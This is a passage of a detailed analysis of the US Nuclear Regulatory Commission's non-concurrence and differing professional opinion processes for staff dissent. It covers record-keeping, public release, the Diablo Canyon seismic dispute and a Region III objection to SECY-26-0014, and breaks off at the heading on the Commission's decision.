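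The employee has no formal right to reply to the evaluation. In 2014 the approver could let the employee read it before the process ended, but the process did not include a written response. Under the 2020 handbook, the approver may discuss the outcome with the employee, and the coordinator must make sure the employee knows when the evaluation is complete. An employee on the concurrence list should also see Section C when it circulates again. The employee can then tell colleagues what they think is wrong with the evaluation, but their objections won't become part of it unless the coordinator revises it.

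The employee can discontinue the process by writing to the coordinator, the approver and the program manager before the review ends and the agency issues the document. The agency then treats the document as if nobody had non-concurred. The managers involved may still pursue the issue, but they no longer have to follow the process.

Before 2020, the form for a discontinued case went into the background section of the document package. That year, the NRC began requiring that the current version of the form be sent to everyone on concurrence. This is useful because a manager who pressures an employee into dropping an objection can no longer count on colleagues overlooking it.

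### Follow-up and the duty to carry on working

Sometimes management keeps the document largely as it is and promises further work, such as a new analysis or a change to guidance. The approver is responsible for making sure the work is done, and should tell the employee when it is finished or when to expect it. The 2014 wording was that the approver "must" tell the employee once the work was complete.

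Harrison had recommended listing all follow-up actions on an internal web page and updating their status regularly. The 2020 handbook provides for posting closed cases on an internal site but doesn't mention the status of follow-up work. This seems like a mistake that would be easy to fix. Once the agency has issued the document, the employee has little leverage, and promised follow-up work is easy to forget if nobody else can see it.

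If the objection is relevant to an ongoing licensing case, the approver also consults the agency's lawyers and decides whether to notify the Atomic Safety and Licensing Board Panel, whose judges hear such cases. If a board calls the employee to testify, the employee can ask the agency's lawyers for help.

An employee who continues to non-concur must still do the work that follows from the final decision. The seismologist might have to help write the cover letter for the amendment or answer the plant owner's questions about it. Doing this work does not count as agreeing with the decision. If employees could refuse it, a specialist whom the agency couldn't easily replace could block a document.

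### The schedule

Under the 2020 handbook, the review schedule depends on the document's due date, and the NRC aims to resolve the non-concurrence without changing that date. If the signer has to change it, managers must make sure that nobody blames the employee or the coordinator for the delay.

The 2014 directive included target times for the early steps. The supervisor ideally had three to five days to comment, the coordinator three to five days to draft the summary of issues, and the employee one or two days to mark it up. In 2020 the NRC dropped these targets and kept only the target for filing.

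The 2026 goal of 11 to 15 business days is tight, judging by the old targets. Done one after another, those three steps would take seven to twelve days, and the evaluation of the objection would still be unfinished. Full-time staff can presumably do the early steps faster, and some of the steps can overlap. But an agreed summary or a second look by colleagues would be easy to rush to meet the goal.

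### Signing before the review ends

Normally the approver signs Section C and notifies the document signer, who then signs the document. In 2014 the signer could sign earlier for "a compelling reason". The signer was usually also the approver, so the executive responsible for answering an objection could sign the document before answering it.

Harrison proposed that the signer be required to coordinate with the director of the Office of Enforcement first. He accepted that the regions and program offices had the authority to make timely technical decisions, but he thought the director should know when somebody planned to cut the process short, because the Office of Enforcement was responsible for how well the process served the people involved. The NRC adopted the requirement in 2020. It also replaced the "compelling reason" with a "rare circumstance" in which the signer must sign before the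 review is complete.

"Coordinate" is a weak word. Harrison's reasoning suggests he didn't intend to give the director a veto, and the handbook doesn't provide for one. The handbook also has no test for when a document "must" go out early. An urgent safety order would be an easy case, but a licence approaching a statutory deadline would be much harder. Still, the signer now has to explain the decision to someone outside their line of management, which may be enough to discourage weak excuses.

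If management signs a document early, the review apparently stays open, since the NRC describes this as signing before the process "is closed". A late finding in the employee's favour would then require the agency to correct a document it had already issued. The employee might also have to wait to challenge the document through a differing professional opinion (DPO), because the NRC describes a DPO on the same issue as available after the non-concurrence is complete and the document has been issued.

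### Can a manager in the signer's own line judge fairly?

The approver and the signer belong to the same line of management, which is the main weakness of the process. The approver may have set the document's due date or approved the disputed approach months earlier. The approver also chooses the coordinator and concurs on the document. By moving the approver's role up a level, the NRC stopped senior executives from judging objections to documents they were about to sign, but it did much less to counter an executive's wish to get the office's work out on time.

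Harrison found that approvers raised far more concerns about the efficiency of the process than about its effectiveness, while employees who had filed non-concurrences did the reverse. Even an unbiased approver, who must decide how much review an objection deserves, is likely to care more about the time the review takes than the person who raised the objection does.

In a survey of staff who had filed formal objections, only 32 percent said that the agency had fully considered their views before making a decision, according to Government Executive's *Staffers at Nuclear Regulatory Commission Report Backlash After Dissent* (2014). The result came out three months after the 2014 directive, so it probably reflects experience of earlier rules. People who lose an argument also tend to think that nobody listened. The survey can't show whether the approvers were unfair or whether the 2020 change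 helped.

The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of NRC's Non-Concurrence Process* was more positive about the interim process, calling it a valuable tool for discussing differing views. It found that staff generally implemented the process as intended, with some room for improvement. This doesn't settle the question of independence, because the interim policy had the document signer make the final decision in most cases. Staff could follow the policy faithfully and the signer could still be biased.

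The decision arguably belongs within the line of management, because those managers know the subject, have the authority to change the document, and are responsible for the consequences of a mistake. An outsider could delay a decision without having to deal with the results. When the NRC encouraged approvers in 2014 to seek expertise elsewhere, it still insisted that the approver's own organisation decide what to change.

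The process has three safeguards against a biased approver. If the employee asks for written reasons, it is harder for the approver to dismiss the objection without engaging with it. Recirculation is probably the strongest safeguard, because it shows colleagues from other offices the objection and the answer while the document can still change, but the approver doesn't have to follow their advice. The employee can also file a differing professional opinion (DPO) later and have an independent panel review it, though by then a plant owner may already be acting on the document.

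These safeguards seem adequate when an objection contains something the approver hadn't considered. They are much weaker when the approver already supports the disputed approach, which may well be when an independent view is most valuable. It would be a modest improvement if the program manager appointed the coordinator from another office. The approver would still make the decision, but someone with less at stake would write the evaluation. The agency already takes staff off their other duties to work on these cases, so using someone from another office shouldn't take much more staff time.

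## Where the record goes and when the public sees it

After a review ends, most NRC employees can read the completed Form 757. If the disputed document is going to the Commission, the Commission also gets a copy of the form. The public normally sees the form only if the employee wants it released and management agrees. These rules come from the 2020 handbook, and the NRC has not publicly confirmed them since the March 2026 revision.

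### What NRC staff can see

Every non-concurrence form is an official agency record, even if the employee asked for no written evaluation or discontinued the process. The NRC must keep the form for as long as it keeps the document it concerns. The office responsible for the document's records is also responsible for the form, and normally files the two together in ADAMS.

An engineer who looks up a licence amendment ten years later should therefore find the objection in the same package. The NRC calls the non-concurrence form a "knowledge management tool". Someone reviewing a similar amendment could use it to learn, for example, why a colleague thought the earthquake data were too old and how management answered.

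The form does not normally go into ADAMS until the case is over. The coordinator then sends the final version to everyone on concurrence, and the program manager lists the case on an internal website, whether or not the form is public. Forms that contain allegations or safeguards information (sensitive details about plant security) go into a different record system. Managers can also restrict access within the agency, for example to protect a company's proprietary information, but they should consult the program manager first.

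It is less clear what happens to a form that the employee withdraws during rapid resolution. The NRC treats all non-concurrence forms as official records, so it presumably keeps this one too. But a dispute that ends during screening may never get a tracking number.

### What the Commission receives

An office director or regional administrator who sends a signed document to the EDO's office must enclose any associated non-concurrence form. The EDO must do the same when sending documents to the Commission. The NRC wants the EDO and the Commission to know about the disagreement and how the staff handled it, especially when the staff are recommending a decision.

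The document signer decides, in coordination with the approver, whether to mention the non-concurrence in the text as well. SECY-26-0014, the paper on reactor inspections, mentions it as "an alternative view". If the employee discontinues the process, the EDO decides whether to tell the Commission about the case and whether to enclose the form.

This discretion is in tension with the Commission's own procedures. Under *Decision Documents* (2016), a chapter of the NRC's Internal Commission Procedures, SECY papers should include "discussion of any significant differing opinions that arose during the process." Papers longer than five pages should also have a summary with a statement on any dissenting views. In the 2020 handbook, the NRC quotes the first rule without the words "discussion of", so enclosing the form might be enough under that version. The 2016 wording also calls for the staff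 to discuss a significant disagreement in the paper itself, although a signer could decide that a particular non-concurrence was not significant.

The NRC (2026) reissued the procedures on 6 August 2026, and the chapter on decision documents still has a section on the format of staff papers. That section probably still includes the rule on differing opinions, though the evidence is indirect. In an appendix with the same date, *Alternate Rulemaking Procedures for Finalizing Executive Order 14300 Rulemakings* (2026), the Commission waived seven numbered items of the format for papers on final rules under the executive order. It did not waive item 10, which was the rule on differing opinions in the 2016 edition. The numbering has probably stayed the same, because the appendix places the list on the same pages as in that edition.

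If so, the Commission did waive the rule about mentioning dissenting views in the summary, which was part of item 1. It said commissioners were already heavily engaged in these rules. The appendix covers 17 final rules and gives commissioners 10 or 15 business days to vote on each, with an initial extension of two days available instead of the usual five. A commissioner in a hurry is more likely to read a summary than an enclosure, so a staff objection to one of these rules may now be easier to miss. The waiver ends 30 days after the NRC publishes the last rule on the list.

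Mentioning a non-concurrence in the text of a SECY paper probably matters more to the public than to the commissioners, who get the form anyway. Under the 2016 procedures, most SECY papers become public after 10 business days, but an enclosed form that the NRC has marked non-public is presumably left out. If the signer also left the dispute out of the text, an outside reader could not tell from the paper that anyone objected.

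### How management decides on public release

The NRC's general policy is to publish SECY papers, and staff who want to withhold one for reasons of internal sensitivity must justify it. With non-concurrence forms, the default is the other way round. The NRC keeps a form non-public unless it passes four steps:

1. **The employee asked for a written evaluation.**
2. **The employee still wants management to consider release when the review ends.**
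3. **The agency reviews the form for sensitive information.** The coordinator helps organise this review under the NRC's general rules on protecting and releasing information. The agency's lawyers must concur on release if the form contains legally privileged material or otherwise involves NRC attorneys.
4. **Management decides whether release is appropriate.** It can publish the whole form, publish it with redactions or withhold it.

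If a case is discontinued, its form is for internal use only, whatever the employee chose at the start. Forms about the high-level waste repository program are another exception, since separate federal regulations determine whether they must be public.

The 2020 handbook does not identify the manager who makes the final decision on public release. The NRC assigned that decision to the approver in the 2019 edition of Form 757. If that is still the practice, the executive who answered the objection also decides whether the public can see both the objection and the answer.

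Apart from the rules on sensitive information, the NRC's handbook doesn't define when release is "appropriate". It sets no deadline for the decision. Management doesn't have to give the employee reasons for a refusal, and the employee can't appeal it within the process. A manager could therefore withhold a form that was embarrassing but harmless. It would be better to require release, with any necessary redactions, whenever the employee wants it and the review finds nothing the agency needs to protect.

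Giving the employee a say makes sense because the form includes their name, title and office, and publication could bring unwanted attention or make it harder for them to get another job. But public access then depends on how comfortable the employee is with publicity, which may have little to do with how important the issue is.

In a published form, only Section C is the agency's official position. The employee's reasons in Section A and the supervisor's comments in Section B are personal opinions. The public normally gets the form too late to influence the review, because the NRC doesn't put it in ADAMS until the process is complete.

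### Requests from the public and Congress

The form may become public even if the employee wants it kept non-public. Anyone can request it under the Freedom of Information Act, and the NRC must then consider releasing it.

The act has exemptions, including one that agencies often use for internal deliberations, so the NRC might redact much of a form or withhold it. But the agency would need an exemption to do so, and the requester could appeal and eventually go to court. A request under the act is therefore a stronger way to get the form published than the employee's own request to management.

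An outsider can't easily tell whether there is a record to request, because the NRC's list of closed cases is on an internal site and the document may not mention the dispute. A journalist could ask for every non-concurrence form from a particular office or year, but would have little way of knowing beforehand whether any existed.

Congress can ask for the forms too. Lawmakers wrote to Nieh on 18 September 2026 to request non-concurrences, among other material, within 15 days (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2026). They were concerned about the scale of the changes under Executive Order 14300, which they put at 47 regulations, 27 rulemakings and 71 guidance documents. They also asked the agency to justify each significant change. Non-concurrences could help them check those justifications, since a form may contain a specialist's reasons for thinking a change was unsafe or poorly supported.

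The handbook does not require anyone to tell the employee when a member of the public or Congress requests the form. An employee who kept it non-public to avoid attention might well want a warning.

### Federal Register notices and licensing hearings

When the NRC seeks public comment on a document that has a public non-concurrence, it must mention the non-concurrence in the Federal Register notice and give the form's ADAMS number. This applies to proposed rules, policies and draft technical documents, and to the final version of a document on which the agency has already taken comments. The approver can add a summary of the objection and the agency's response.

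This is one of the more useful rules for the public, because people who comment can learn from the notice that an expert objected and then read the objection. For example, the NRC proposed a radiation protection rule on 15 July 2026. According to the lawmakers' letter, the proposal would remove requirements that implement the principle of keeping doses "as low as reasonably achievable". If an employee had non-concurred on that proposal and management had released the form, the notice would have had to cite it.

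If the form is non-public, staff or managers must coordinate with the director of the Office of Enforcement on whether to discuss the technical details. They may publish nothing about it, so a reader can't assume that everyone at the agency agreed just because there is no reference to a non-concurrence.

The approver can also notify the Atomic Safety and Licensing Board Panel of a non-concurrence relevant to one of its cases, whether or not the form is public. But notification again depends on the official who answered the objection, who may not want to draw the judges' attention to it.

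The approver's choice may matter more under the NRC's new hearing rules, which cover contested proceedings noticed on or after 3 December 2026. According to the National Law Review, the agency eliminated the hearing file that its staff previously had to provide. Without it, the other parties have one less source of agency documents that might reveal an internal dispute. It is unclear how often the file contained such documents.

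### Removing the signs of a dispute

While an employee is objecting, the document's concurrence page shows the non-concurrence the same way it would show a concurrence. If the employee later concurs or discontinues the process, the NRC requires staff to remove this mark but keeps the form.

| How the disagreement ends | Concurrence page of the issued document | Form 757 |
|---|---|---|
| The employee continues to non-concur | Shows the non-concurrence | Kept; management may release it if the employee asks |
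| The employee concurs | Shows only the concurrence | Kept; management may release it if the employee asks |
| The employee discontinues the process and concurs | Shows only the concurrence | Kept for internal use |
| The employee discontinues the process and asks for removal from concurrence | Does not show the employee | Kept for internal use |
| The employee asks for removal without ever filing | Does not show the employee | None exists |

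The best argument for removing the mark is that a document should show people's final positions. An employee who concurs after management fixes a calculation is vouching for the corrected text, and a "non-concur" next to their name would misrepresent their view. Similarly, a scientific paper doesn't list every mistake a co-author caught in an early draft. Removing the mark may also make disputes easier to settle, because management can get a document without a non-concurrence by fixing the problem, and the employee can accept the fix without leaving a permanent mark against colleagues.

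Under this rule, readers cannot tell from the document that a dispute took place. They might want to know about it if the fix was only partial, if new evidence revived the concern, or if the employee concurred mainly because they were tired of arguing. An NRC engineer can still find the form in the package, but a member of the public can find it only if management has released it. The rule also hides some of the agency's successes, since objections that led to real improvements often end with the employee concurring.

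The rule seems reasonable for an employee who sincerely concurs. It is much harder to defend when someone discontinues the process and asks to be removed from concurrence, because that person may still think the document is wrong and a clean concurrence page doesn't show this. The NRC could add a neutral note that a reviewer, left unnamed, had withdrawn from the concurrence chain after a formal objection.

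The NRC also has no clear rule for cases where an employee concurs on a proposed rule and management then publishes the non-concurrence form. The official copy of the document must not show a non-concurrence, but the Federal Register notice must refer to any public non-concurrence. For a proposed rule, the notice is usually the document itself, so it is hard to see how staff could comply with both requirements.

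## How a non-concurrence differs from a differing professional opinion

An employee files a non-concurrence to disagree with a draft and a differing professional opinion (DPO) to disagree with an established position. The NRC treats a position as established once it appears in a signed and dated memorandum, letter, paper or similar official record.

A DPO can also be broader than a non-concurrence, which is about one document. An employee can use a DPO to challenge any policy or technical position related to the agency's mission, including one that appears in many documents or that the agency adopted years before the employee arrived.

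The procedure described here comes from Management Directive 10.159, which the NRC (2023) approved in July 2023. The March 2026 revision shortened the time goals and added screening for safety significance, but it is unclear how much else it changed.

### Who can file a DPO

Any employee except commissioners and staff in confidential or policymaking posts can file a differing professional opinion (DPO), whatever their role in the disputed decision. Agency lawyers can't file a DPO or a non-concurrence on a dispute in which they represent the agency.

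Contractors and subcontractors can also file a DPO on matters connected with their work for the NRC, which is an advantage over the non-concurrence process, which excludes contractors completely. If a contract doesn't have enough money left to pay for preparing the DPO, the contractor can ask the agency for more. However, contractors can't appeal a DPO decision.

The NRC doesn't accept fully anonymous differing professional opinions, but it does accept confidential ones. The employee gives an unsigned submission to a manager or the program manager, who agrees to act as a surrogate and passes messages between the employee and everyone else. The agency doesn't guarantee that this will keep the employee's identity confidential, partly because anyone can request the records under the Freedom of Information Act.

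The DPO program excludes many of the same subjects as the non-concurrence process, such as allegations of wrongdoing and issues subject to collective bargaining. It also excludes issues under review by the Commission, and issues it has already handled unless there is significant new information.

Once the staff have signed a paper and sent it to the Commission, it is too late to non-concur, and the exclusion for Commission business may make it too early for a DPO. The agency evidently expects some overlap between DPOs and Commission business, because the DPO form includes a question about whether the issue is relevant to a pending Commission decision. An employee who wants to be sure that the commissioners see an objection should non-concur while the paper is still a draft.

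### Screening and the Tiger Team

Before filing a differing professional opinion, an employee normally has to try informal discussion. The employee then uses NRC Form 680 to describe the agency's position, their own view and the consequences of ignoring that view. They rate the issue's urgency, safety significance and complexity as high, medium or low, as Harrison wanted employees to do for non-concurrences. They can also nominate people for the review panel, in order of preference.

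The program manager screens the form with the director of the Office of Enforcement, with a goal of finishing in 10 business days. The program manager then assigns an accepted case to the head of the office or region responsible for the disputed position. The program manager can also attempt rapid resolution, with a goal of another 10 business days.

Rapid resolution of a differing professional opinion works much as it does for a non-concurrence, except that managers must write down any agreement and email it to the employee. The 2020 non-concurrence handbook doesn't require this, so an employee who settles a non-concurrence should probably ask for the agreement in writing.

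The Tiger Team, which the NRC introduced in 2023, is a list of specialists from across the agency who can give quick advice on a new differing professional opinion (DPO). They may recommend an informal solution, suggest panel members or judge how urgent and significant the issue is. They can also advise that the DPO repeats an old issue, in which case the program manager may reject it. The Office of Enforcement tries to leave out specialists who directly helped form the disputed position. The Tiger Team doesn't replace the panel, but its advice could determine whether a case reaches one.

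### The panel

The program manager works with the employee, the director of the Office of Enforcement and the official who will decide the case to set up the panel. It normally has three members, including one from the employee's list if the employee provided one. If the deciding official already agrees with the employee completely, a panel may be unnecessary.

The chair must be a senior executive or a senior-level adviser, normally from outside the office handling the case. The employee's immediate supervisor and that supervisor's boss can never be the chair. No member should have authority over the employee and, "to the extent possible", no member should have directly participated in forming the disputed position. Only the Executive Director for Operations (EDO) can approve exceptions to the membership rules.

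The panel members and the employee first agree on a summary of the issues. If the employee doesn't reply within 10 business days, the panel can proceed with the original submission. It then examines records and interviews people. If an issue is highly specialised, the panel can seek help from an outside body such as a national laboratory.

The panel that reviews a differing professional opinion is not supposed to consider the employee's qualifications or possible motives. The 2020 non-concurrence handbook has no equivalent rule, though a junior engineer disputing the work of a well-known specialist could benefit from one.

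The panel aims to send its report to the deciding official within 75 business days, with a copy to the employee. Its conclusions and recommendations don't bind the official.

### The decision and the appeal

The head of the office or region that produced the disputed document normally decides a differing professional opinion or delegates the decision to a deputy. The goal is to issue the decision, with reasons, within 30 business days of receiving the panel's report.

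The panel is fairly independent, but the office director who makes the decision often isn't, because the director may have approved the disputed position or may supervise the people who wrote it. The panel does make it harder for the director to reject an opinion on weak grounds, because the director has to explain the decision to an employee who has read the panel's report.

Follow-up work is more formal after a differing professional opinion than after a non-concurrence. The deciding official assigns tasks in a separate memorandum, the responsible managers set completion dates, and the program manager records what they do. If the work is late, managers must explain why and set a new date.

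An employee who disagrees with the decision has 15 business days to appeal, usually to the EDO, or to the Commission if the office concerned reports directly to it. The employee should explain what is technically wrong with the decision and can't widen the dispute. The official who made the decision responds in writing. The EDO can review the appeal in any way, without setting up a new panel, and the result is final.

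### Time goals and publication

The overall goal for a DPO is 135 business days: 10 for screening, 10 for rapid resolution, 10 for setting up a panel, 75 for the panel's report and 30 for the decision. An appeal has its own goal of 77. An employee who used the full 15 days to appeal could therefore wait 227 business days, or about ten and a half months, even if everyone met their goals.

The previous directive (NRC, 2015) set a shorter goal of 120 days for finishing a DPO and required the EDO's approval for any extension. The 2023 version allowed the director of the Office of Enforcement to approve extensions.

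The new maximum for an entire differing professional opinion is 21 business days, less than a third of the earlier goal for the panel's report alone. To meet it, the agency will probably have to make panel reviews much shorter or go without a panel in some cases.

While a DPO is open, the NRC restricts the submission and the panel's report to people who need to know, but a non-concurrence form goes to everyone in the concurrence chain. Once the DPO closes, the program manager puts the submission, the panel's report, the decision and any appeal into a case file, which the agency keeps for 30 years.

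The program manager asks the employee about public release, but the official who decided the differing professional opinion makes the final decision. Non-concurrences may involve the same conflict of interest. The employee can ask the agency to remove their name from the public version, an option the 2020 non-concurrence rules don't specifically offer.

The table compares the two processes as they stood before March 2026.

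| Feature | Non-concurrence | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A draft in formal concurrence | An established position or decision |
| Eligibility | Employees with a role in the document, or others whom managers admit; no contractors | Nearly all employees, and contractors on their NRC work |
| Reviewer | A coordinator whom the approver chooses, or the approver | Normally a three-member panel, with a chair from another office |
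| Decider | Normally the senior executive above the signer | The head of the responsible office or region, or a deputy |
| Appeal | None on the outcome; a DPO may follow | To the EDO or the Commission; employees only |
| Time goal | The document's normal schedule | 135 business days, plus 77 for an appeal |
| Effect on the document | The signer normally waits for the review | The position normally stays in force |
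| Publication | Management may release the form if the employee asks | Management may release the case file after the case closes |

### Why the NRC has both

The NRC already had a DPO program when it introduced the non-concurrence process in 2006. With only DPOs, an employee who saw a mistake in a draft and couldn't resolve it informally would have had to wait until the agency adopted the mistake before anyone had to answer the objection in writing.

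The same objection is more likely to change a document if it is raised before signing, because the document is usually much easier to fix then. If a seismologist is right that a draft licence amendment relies on outdated earthquake data, the staff can redo the analysis and change the amendment. Six months after signing, the plant's owner may have bought equipment or changed its procedures because of the approval, and the agency would have to reopen a decision it had publicly defended.

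A non-concurrence can't help when crucial evidence appears after the document is issued, and it leaves the decision with the employee's own line of management. A differing professional opinion includes a panel and an appeal, which should help most when the managers directly above the employee have already made up their minds.

The drawback is that the more independent review comes when the document is hardest to change. The NRC could convene a panel for the few non-concurrences that raise serious safety questions, before the document is signed. That would delay some important documents, but mistakes in those documents would do the most harm.

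### From a non-concurrence to a DPO

The NRC lets an employee whose non-concurrence fails raise the same concerns again in a DPO, but the employee must submit Form 680 and go through a new screening. There is no deadline for submitting the form, and a new panel reviews the issue.

An employee can file a differing professional opinion (DPO) without having filed a non-concurrence first. Someone who asked for removal from concurrence, or who first saw the document after publication, can file a DPO after trying informal discussion. An employee who files a DPO while the document is still a draft may get it back with a suggestion to non-concur.

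The 2023 directive's ban on repeat issues covers those the agency has already handled as DPOs, so a failed non-concurrence shouldn't prevent an employee from filing a DPO on the same issue. The 2026 revision may have changed this. According to Nuclear News, the NRC now checks whether it has already addressed an issue and, if it has, spends no new resources on it. If an answered non-concurrence counts as "addressed", employees who object early could lose access to the independent panel. The agency should explicitly rule this out, because otherwise some employees would be better off waiting to object until the document is signed.

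### Michael Peck and Diablo Canyon

Michael Peck used both processes to challenge the NRC's handling of earthquake risk at Diablo Canyon, a two-reactor plant on the California coast owned by Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E). He worked at the plant as the NRC's senior resident inspector. The agency's records list his non-concurrence as NCP-2012-001 and his DPO as DPO-2013-002.

The dispute began with a seismic feature about a mile from the plant, later called the Shoreline fault, which PG&E told the NRC about in November 2008. In January 2011 the company reported that this and two other local faults could produce about 70 percent more ground motion than the "double design earthquake". PG&E had used this hypothetical earthquake to meet the NRC's requirement that the plant could shut down safely.

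PG&E estimated that the Shoreline fault could produce a peak ground acceleration of between 0.69 and 0.74 g, where 1 g is the acceleration due to gravity. This was above the double design earthquake's peak of 0.4 g. But PG&E had also analysed a magnitude 7.5 earthquake on another fault, the Hosgri, with a peak of 0.75 g. The company argued that its equipment would still work because the Hosgri analysis covered stronger shaking.

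Peck set out his objection in the non-concurrence form, which Allison Macfarlane, the NRC's chairman, later sent to a member of Congress (Macfarlane, 2014). He argued that PG&E couldn't substitute one analysis for the other because they used different methods, assumptions and acceptance limits. In some parts of the plant, including the level of the containment building where the cooling fans stood, the earthquake with the lower peak set the tougher requirement. PG&E had not shown that the fans would work if the double design earthquake's shaking increased by 70 percent, or that the reactor's cooling system would stay within the stress limits of the engineering code.

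According to Peck's chronology, the NRC concluded in August 2011 that a comparison with the Hosgri earthquake alone was insufficient. But in a draft inspection report, the agency accepted PG&E's assessment as an initial basis for reasonable assurance that the equipment would withstand the shaking. Peck refused to concur and recommended that the NRC cite PG&E for violating its own procedure for deciding whether equipment was operable.

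Peck filed the objection in January 2012, more than a year after he first raised the issues, according to Friends of the Earth's *Diablo Canyon secret document details federal safety alarm* (2014), a statement from an environmental group that campaigned against the plant. He wrote that calling equipment inoperable didn't necessarily mean it was unsafe. Calling it inoperable would have meant more NRC involvement before PG&E could keep running the plant beyond the time limits for out-of-service equipment.

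Peck didn't get the result he wanted, and the following year he filed a DPO. New Times, a local newspaper, dated it to 19 July 2013, while Friends of the Earth's *Nuclear regulator again rebuffs safety inspectors concerns of quake safety* (2014) put it in June. Peck was now challenging much more than one inspection report. In the filing, *Differing Professional Opinion*, he argued that the NRC staff had acted inconsistently with the agency's regulations and the plant's operating licence. He wanted PG&E to obtain a licence amendment covering the new earthquake data and, New Times reported, wanted the plant closed in the meantime.

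The DPO also went to different officials. The inspection report came from Region IV, one of the NRC's regional offices, so a non-concurrence on it would normally have stayed within that region's management. The NRC assigned the DPO to Eric Leeds, who ran the Office of Nuclear Reactor Regulation at headquarters, and required a panel.

The decision was due on 29 November 2013, but the panel didn't finish its report until May 2014. The panel ruled against Peck, and the decision that followed went against him too. He appealed, and on 9 September 2014 the EDO agreed with the original decision, according to an NRC communications plan. The agency held that Diablo Canyon was still within its approved design and licensing basis.

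The two sides disagreed less about the immediate danger than the calls for closure might suggest. In *Diablo's Former Inspector Explains*, Peck was concerned about the plant operating outside its design basis and losing safety margin as a result, and the article noted no immediate or significant safety issue. The two sides mainly disputed which earthquake analysis the licence required and whether PG&E could keep operating the plant before completing it. It is therefore hard to judge the DPO process by the result, since a fair panel could have ruled against Peck on the licence.

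The timing is easier to criticise. Even counting from July, the DPO took almost 14 months, including the appeal, and the NRC withheld the file from the public throughout. The non-concurrence was already public, and when Representative Lois Capps asked for it at a hearing in December 2013, agency staff sent her office a copy before the hearing ended.

The Associated Press revealed the DPO in August 2014. The NRC released the case file on 10 September, the day after the EDO's decision, and an internal email asked staff to make it public ["urgently"](NRC). Friends of the Earth accused the agency of suppressing the report for more than a year. The 2023 rules would still have let the NRC withhold the file until the appeal ended, so how long the public waits depends on how quickly the agency works.

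Peck himself was more conciliatory. In his 15 September statement, *Summary of the Diablo Canyon Differing Profession Opinion (DPO)*, Peck (2014) said the NRC had "carefully considered" his recommendations.

Friends of the Earth continued the dispute from outside the NRC by petitioning for enforcement action. The NRC's notice about the petition, *Pacific Gas and Electric Company* (2017), describes an objection close to the one in Peck's non-concurrence five years earlier. The group argued that the staff could not ensure an adequate safety margin by treating the new earthquake data as a "lesser-included case" within the Hosgri earthquake.

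## Cases from filing to outcome

The NRC has published enough about three non-concurrences to follow each from objection to decision, although it has not made the form for one of them public. The cases concern the screening of inspection findings, a legal question about a new reactor design, and a staff assessment of a gas-cooled reactor that the Department of Energy was planning.

| | NCP-2025-006 | NCP-2025-003 | NCP-2013-015 |
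|---|---|---|---|
| Disputed document | SECY-26-0014, on reactor inspections | Letter to GE-Hitachi interpreting a regulation | Assessment of licensing issues for the Next Generation Nuclear Plant |
| Who objected | The official who had to concur for Region III | Two senior engineers and a branch chief, all contributors | Three project managers who had co-written it |
| Date of objection | 7 October 2025 | 16 April 2025 | November 2013 |
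| Date of management's answer | Not public | 14 July 2025 | Apparently mid-2014 |
| Change to the document | Unclear | None | Management agreed to add text |
| Final status | Apparently continued to non-concur | All continued to non-concur | Apparently one concurred and two did not |

### The threshold for an inspection finding

NRC inspectors sometimes find that a plant's operator has failed to meet a requirement or standard for a reason it could have foreseen and corrected. As Morgan Lewis explained, the agency calls this a performance deficiency and must then decide whether it is "more than minor". If it is, it becomes an inspection finding and appears in a public report with a colour for its safety significance (green for very low, then white, yellow and red). The operator must also correct minor deficiencies, but the NRC doesn't record them as findings. Since the vast majority of findings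 are green, the threshold largely determines how much the public can read about small failures at nuclear plants.

The NRC staff's *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (SECY-26-0014, 2026) argued that the threshold depended too much on individual judgment. The four regions had recorded very different numbers of green findings, and the gap peaked in 2013. Training in 2015 made the regions more consistent, but it was given only once, and its effect was fading as inspectors left.

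The staff explained their reasoning in an enclosure, the NRC's *Summary of the Staff's Evaluation of the Proposed More-than-Minor (MTM) Screening Criteria*. Inspectors had to judge, for example, whether a deficiency could "reasonably be viewed as a precursor to a significant event", a phrase nobody had defined. The staff also thought green findings misled the public, because a calculation error with no effect on a piece of equipment could get the same colour as a failure that disabled it.

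The staff proposed that a deficiency should normally have some actual impact before it counted as more than minor. A mistake would be a finding if it caused an unexpected reactor shutdown, but minor if it only could have caused one. A deficiency in equipment that controls an accident would have to make the system inoperable or unavailable to be more than minor. It would be minor if it reduced the safety margin but the system could still do its job.

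Suppose poor maintenance has reduced the flow from a backup cooling pump, but the pump still delivers slightly more water than the plant needs. An inspector could have argued under the old questions that this was a finding because the flow might keep falling. Under the proposal, it would usually be minor, and the operator would deal with it through its corrective action program, which plants use to track and fix their own problems.

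In the same paper, the staff proposed ending a regular team inspection of those corrective action programs and having resident inspectors, who work at the plant, take over most of the team's work. The staff noted that the inspection procedure for problem identification and resolution had produced 972 findings in ten years, of which 12 were white, and none of those 12 came from the team inspection.

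### Region III's objection

The paper's concurrence page is the fullest public evidence of who objected. The block for Region III, which covers the Midwest, lists "JGeissner (non-concur)", dated 7 October 2025. The other three regions had concurred by then. Staff would have had to remove the "non-concur" mark if Geissner had later concurred, so the disagreement presumably remained when King signed the paper in February 2026.

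The staff's 30-page paper mentions the dissent in two sentences and doesn't summarise the argument. The alternative the filer wanted, the supervisor's comments and management's answer are in a non-public enclosure. The public can therefore see who objected but not why, which seems backwards if forms are withheld to protect employees.

Commissioner Crowell revealed part of the argument in *Commissioner Crowell's Comments on SECY-26-0014*, which refers to a "staff differing view associated with this paper", almost certainly the non-concurrence. By his account, the objection was that two changes together could leave problems unnoticed until they became more serious. The new screening would move more problems out of inspection reports and into the operators' corrective action programs, and ending the team inspection would remove an outside check on whether those programs worked.

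This argument is stronger than a complaint about the threshold alone. The staff could reasonably answer that complaint by saying that operators must still fix minor deficiencies. But that answer depends on the corrective action programs working, and the staff were proposing to check those programs less.

The staff addressed the combined effect in their enclosure on screening, without mentioning the non-concurrence. They listed four protections: a yearly engineering inspection, continued attention to problem resolution in other inspections, the resident inspectors, and the decision to keep every area of the plant open to inspection. They also described three changes that colleagues' input had prompted:

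- They widened the threshold so that all inoperable equipment would count as more than minor.
- With agreement from headquarters, inspectors could record a deficiency that had no actual impact if it was new, kept recurring or involved a substantial loss of margin.
- Inspection reports would get a new section listing noteworthy corrective action documents, so that later inspectors could check whether the operator had fixed the problem.

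It is unclear whether Region III's objection led to any of these. ADAMS numbers appear to contain the year and the day of the year on which staff created the record. If so, the main paper and two of its enclosures date from 4 September 2025, while the enclosure on screening dates from 9 October, two days after Region III non-concurred. Staff may well have begun that enclosure in response to the objection, although they could also have been planning it for other reasons.

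### The Commission's decision

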